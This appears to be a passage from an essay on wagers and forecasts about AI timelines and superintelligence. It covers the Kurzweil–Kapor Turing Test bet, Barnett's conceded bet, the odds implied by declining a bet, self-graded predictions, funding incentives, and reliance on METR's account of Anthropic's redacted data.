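The odds on the oldest of these bets have moved towards Kurzweil. Under Kapor and Kurzweil's *By 2029 no computer* (2002), judges exchange text messages with a computer and a person and try to tell them apart. In October 2025, forecasters on Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

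The sceptics lost the only bet in the table that is over. Barnett wrote in November 2022, seven months after making the offer, that he would probably lose. He conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Barnett said the bet had been a bad one even for someone who expected AGI to take a long time, and that anyone who knew the tests could have seen this. This is how a forecaster should behave after a miss, but Barnett and Besiroglu were on the side that expected slow progress, and none of the believers in the table has yet had to pay.

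Colbourn's bet follows one between the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky, in which Caplan paid first because money is no use to Yudkowsky if the world has ended. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn survives, he will have repaid it at about 21% a year above inflation. One reader pointed out that he could have borrowed the money for less. Extinction would cancel either debt, so expecting doom is no reason to choose the more expensive one. Colbourn answered that he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan, but that his main reason was to get people to take the danger seriously. Another reader complained that bets made for publicity are poor evidence of what people believe. The terms show that he is willing to pay heavily in 2028, but not how likely he thinks doom is.

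Refusing a bet reveals even less. Under *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a January 2025 post, Grilo offered to pay $10,000 if superintelligence arrived by the end of 2028, and he suggested that few people accepted because they didn't really believe in short timelines. A reader replied that the terms were bad even for a selfish believer. Suppose a believer gives superintelligence a probability *p*, and a dollar afterwards would be worth only a fraction *v* of a dollar in an ordinary world. She should accept an even bet only if

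p × v > 1 − p.

If a forecaster is 60% confident that superintelligence will arrive by a given date, an even-money bet on it is worth taking only if money keeps at least two-thirds of its value to her afterward. If she expects to be dead or extremely rich by then, she won't think it does. At 90% confidence, money needs to keep only a ninth of its value.

Outside graders don't have this problem. *2025 in AI predictions* marks Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any single human as mostly false. It marks as false the programmer Victor Taelin's claim that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, on which he had offered to bet up to 100,000. It also includes a prediction by Marcus. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster scores their own predictions in five areas. In each area, they gave one task about an 80% chance and a harder one about 20%, so if they were well calibrated, they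 should expect about five of the ten to come true. The forecaster left much of the scoring to two AI models, which is a weakness in a test of AI.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Averaging over every prediction put progress at 75% of the scenario's pace, or 84% using the median. Averaging over categories gave 58–66%, and they used about 65% as their headline figure because they thought it the better measure, whereas people protecting a prophecy would have been tempted to use the 84%.

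### Who gains

AI companies raise money from people who expect rapid progress, and campaign groups raise it from people who fear that progress. Robbins writes that a billionaire funds ControlAI, the group behind the politicians' letter, from the United States. METR depends on AI companies for access. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access, and Anthropic can set the terms. METR says that none of its employees owned Anthropic shares at the time of the report, and that a researcher who gets a job offer from a company during a project would now have to step aside.

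Critics have interests too. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI for copyright violations. Naam asks for paid subscriptions in the post that disputes the forecasts, and Marcus sells books critical of the AI industry.

None of this shows that money has changed anyone's forecast. Brundage offered his 10-to-1 odds two months after leaving OpenAI, so his salary there can't be the whole explanation, though he had little time to change his mind. OpenAI reported only a small increase in its rate of progress, although a larger one would have impressed investors. Selection seems a more likely cause of early forecasts than bribery. An organisation that exists to reduce the danger of AI will mostly hire people who already think it is dangerous, and someone who stops thinking so will probably leave. That would keep the field's average forecast early even if everyone forecast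 honestly. To test this, a researcher would have to track people's forecasts as they join and leave these organisations.

### Whose word it rests on

Kelly found that groups survive a failed date more often when the date comes from a source many people already accept than when it comes from one person's revelation. METR's published time horizons resemble an accepted source in that a forecaster whose prediction fails can say she extended the trend badly and go on trusting the measurements, as a Millerite could go on trusting the Book of Daniel. That could help a community of forecasters outlast several misses. The difference is that anyone can check her calculations, and a critic with better data can show that the trend itself is misleading. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* bases most of its case against the forecasts on figures that OpenAI and Google published.

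Anthropic hasn't released figures of the same quality, so outsiders judging the November forecast depend on the word of METR, which saw evidence that Anthropic then redacted. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said the redacted evidence included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Cotra, who works at METR, has called for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

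Outside researchers have examined Anthropic's undisclosed data, and the company could publish it at any time, so it differs from a prophet's revelation. But if 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, readers won't be able to tell whether Anthropic's figures were wrong, METR misread them or the forecasters made too much of them. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors should weaken as the methods age, and publishing the redacted pages in 2028 would let readers see which mistake was made.
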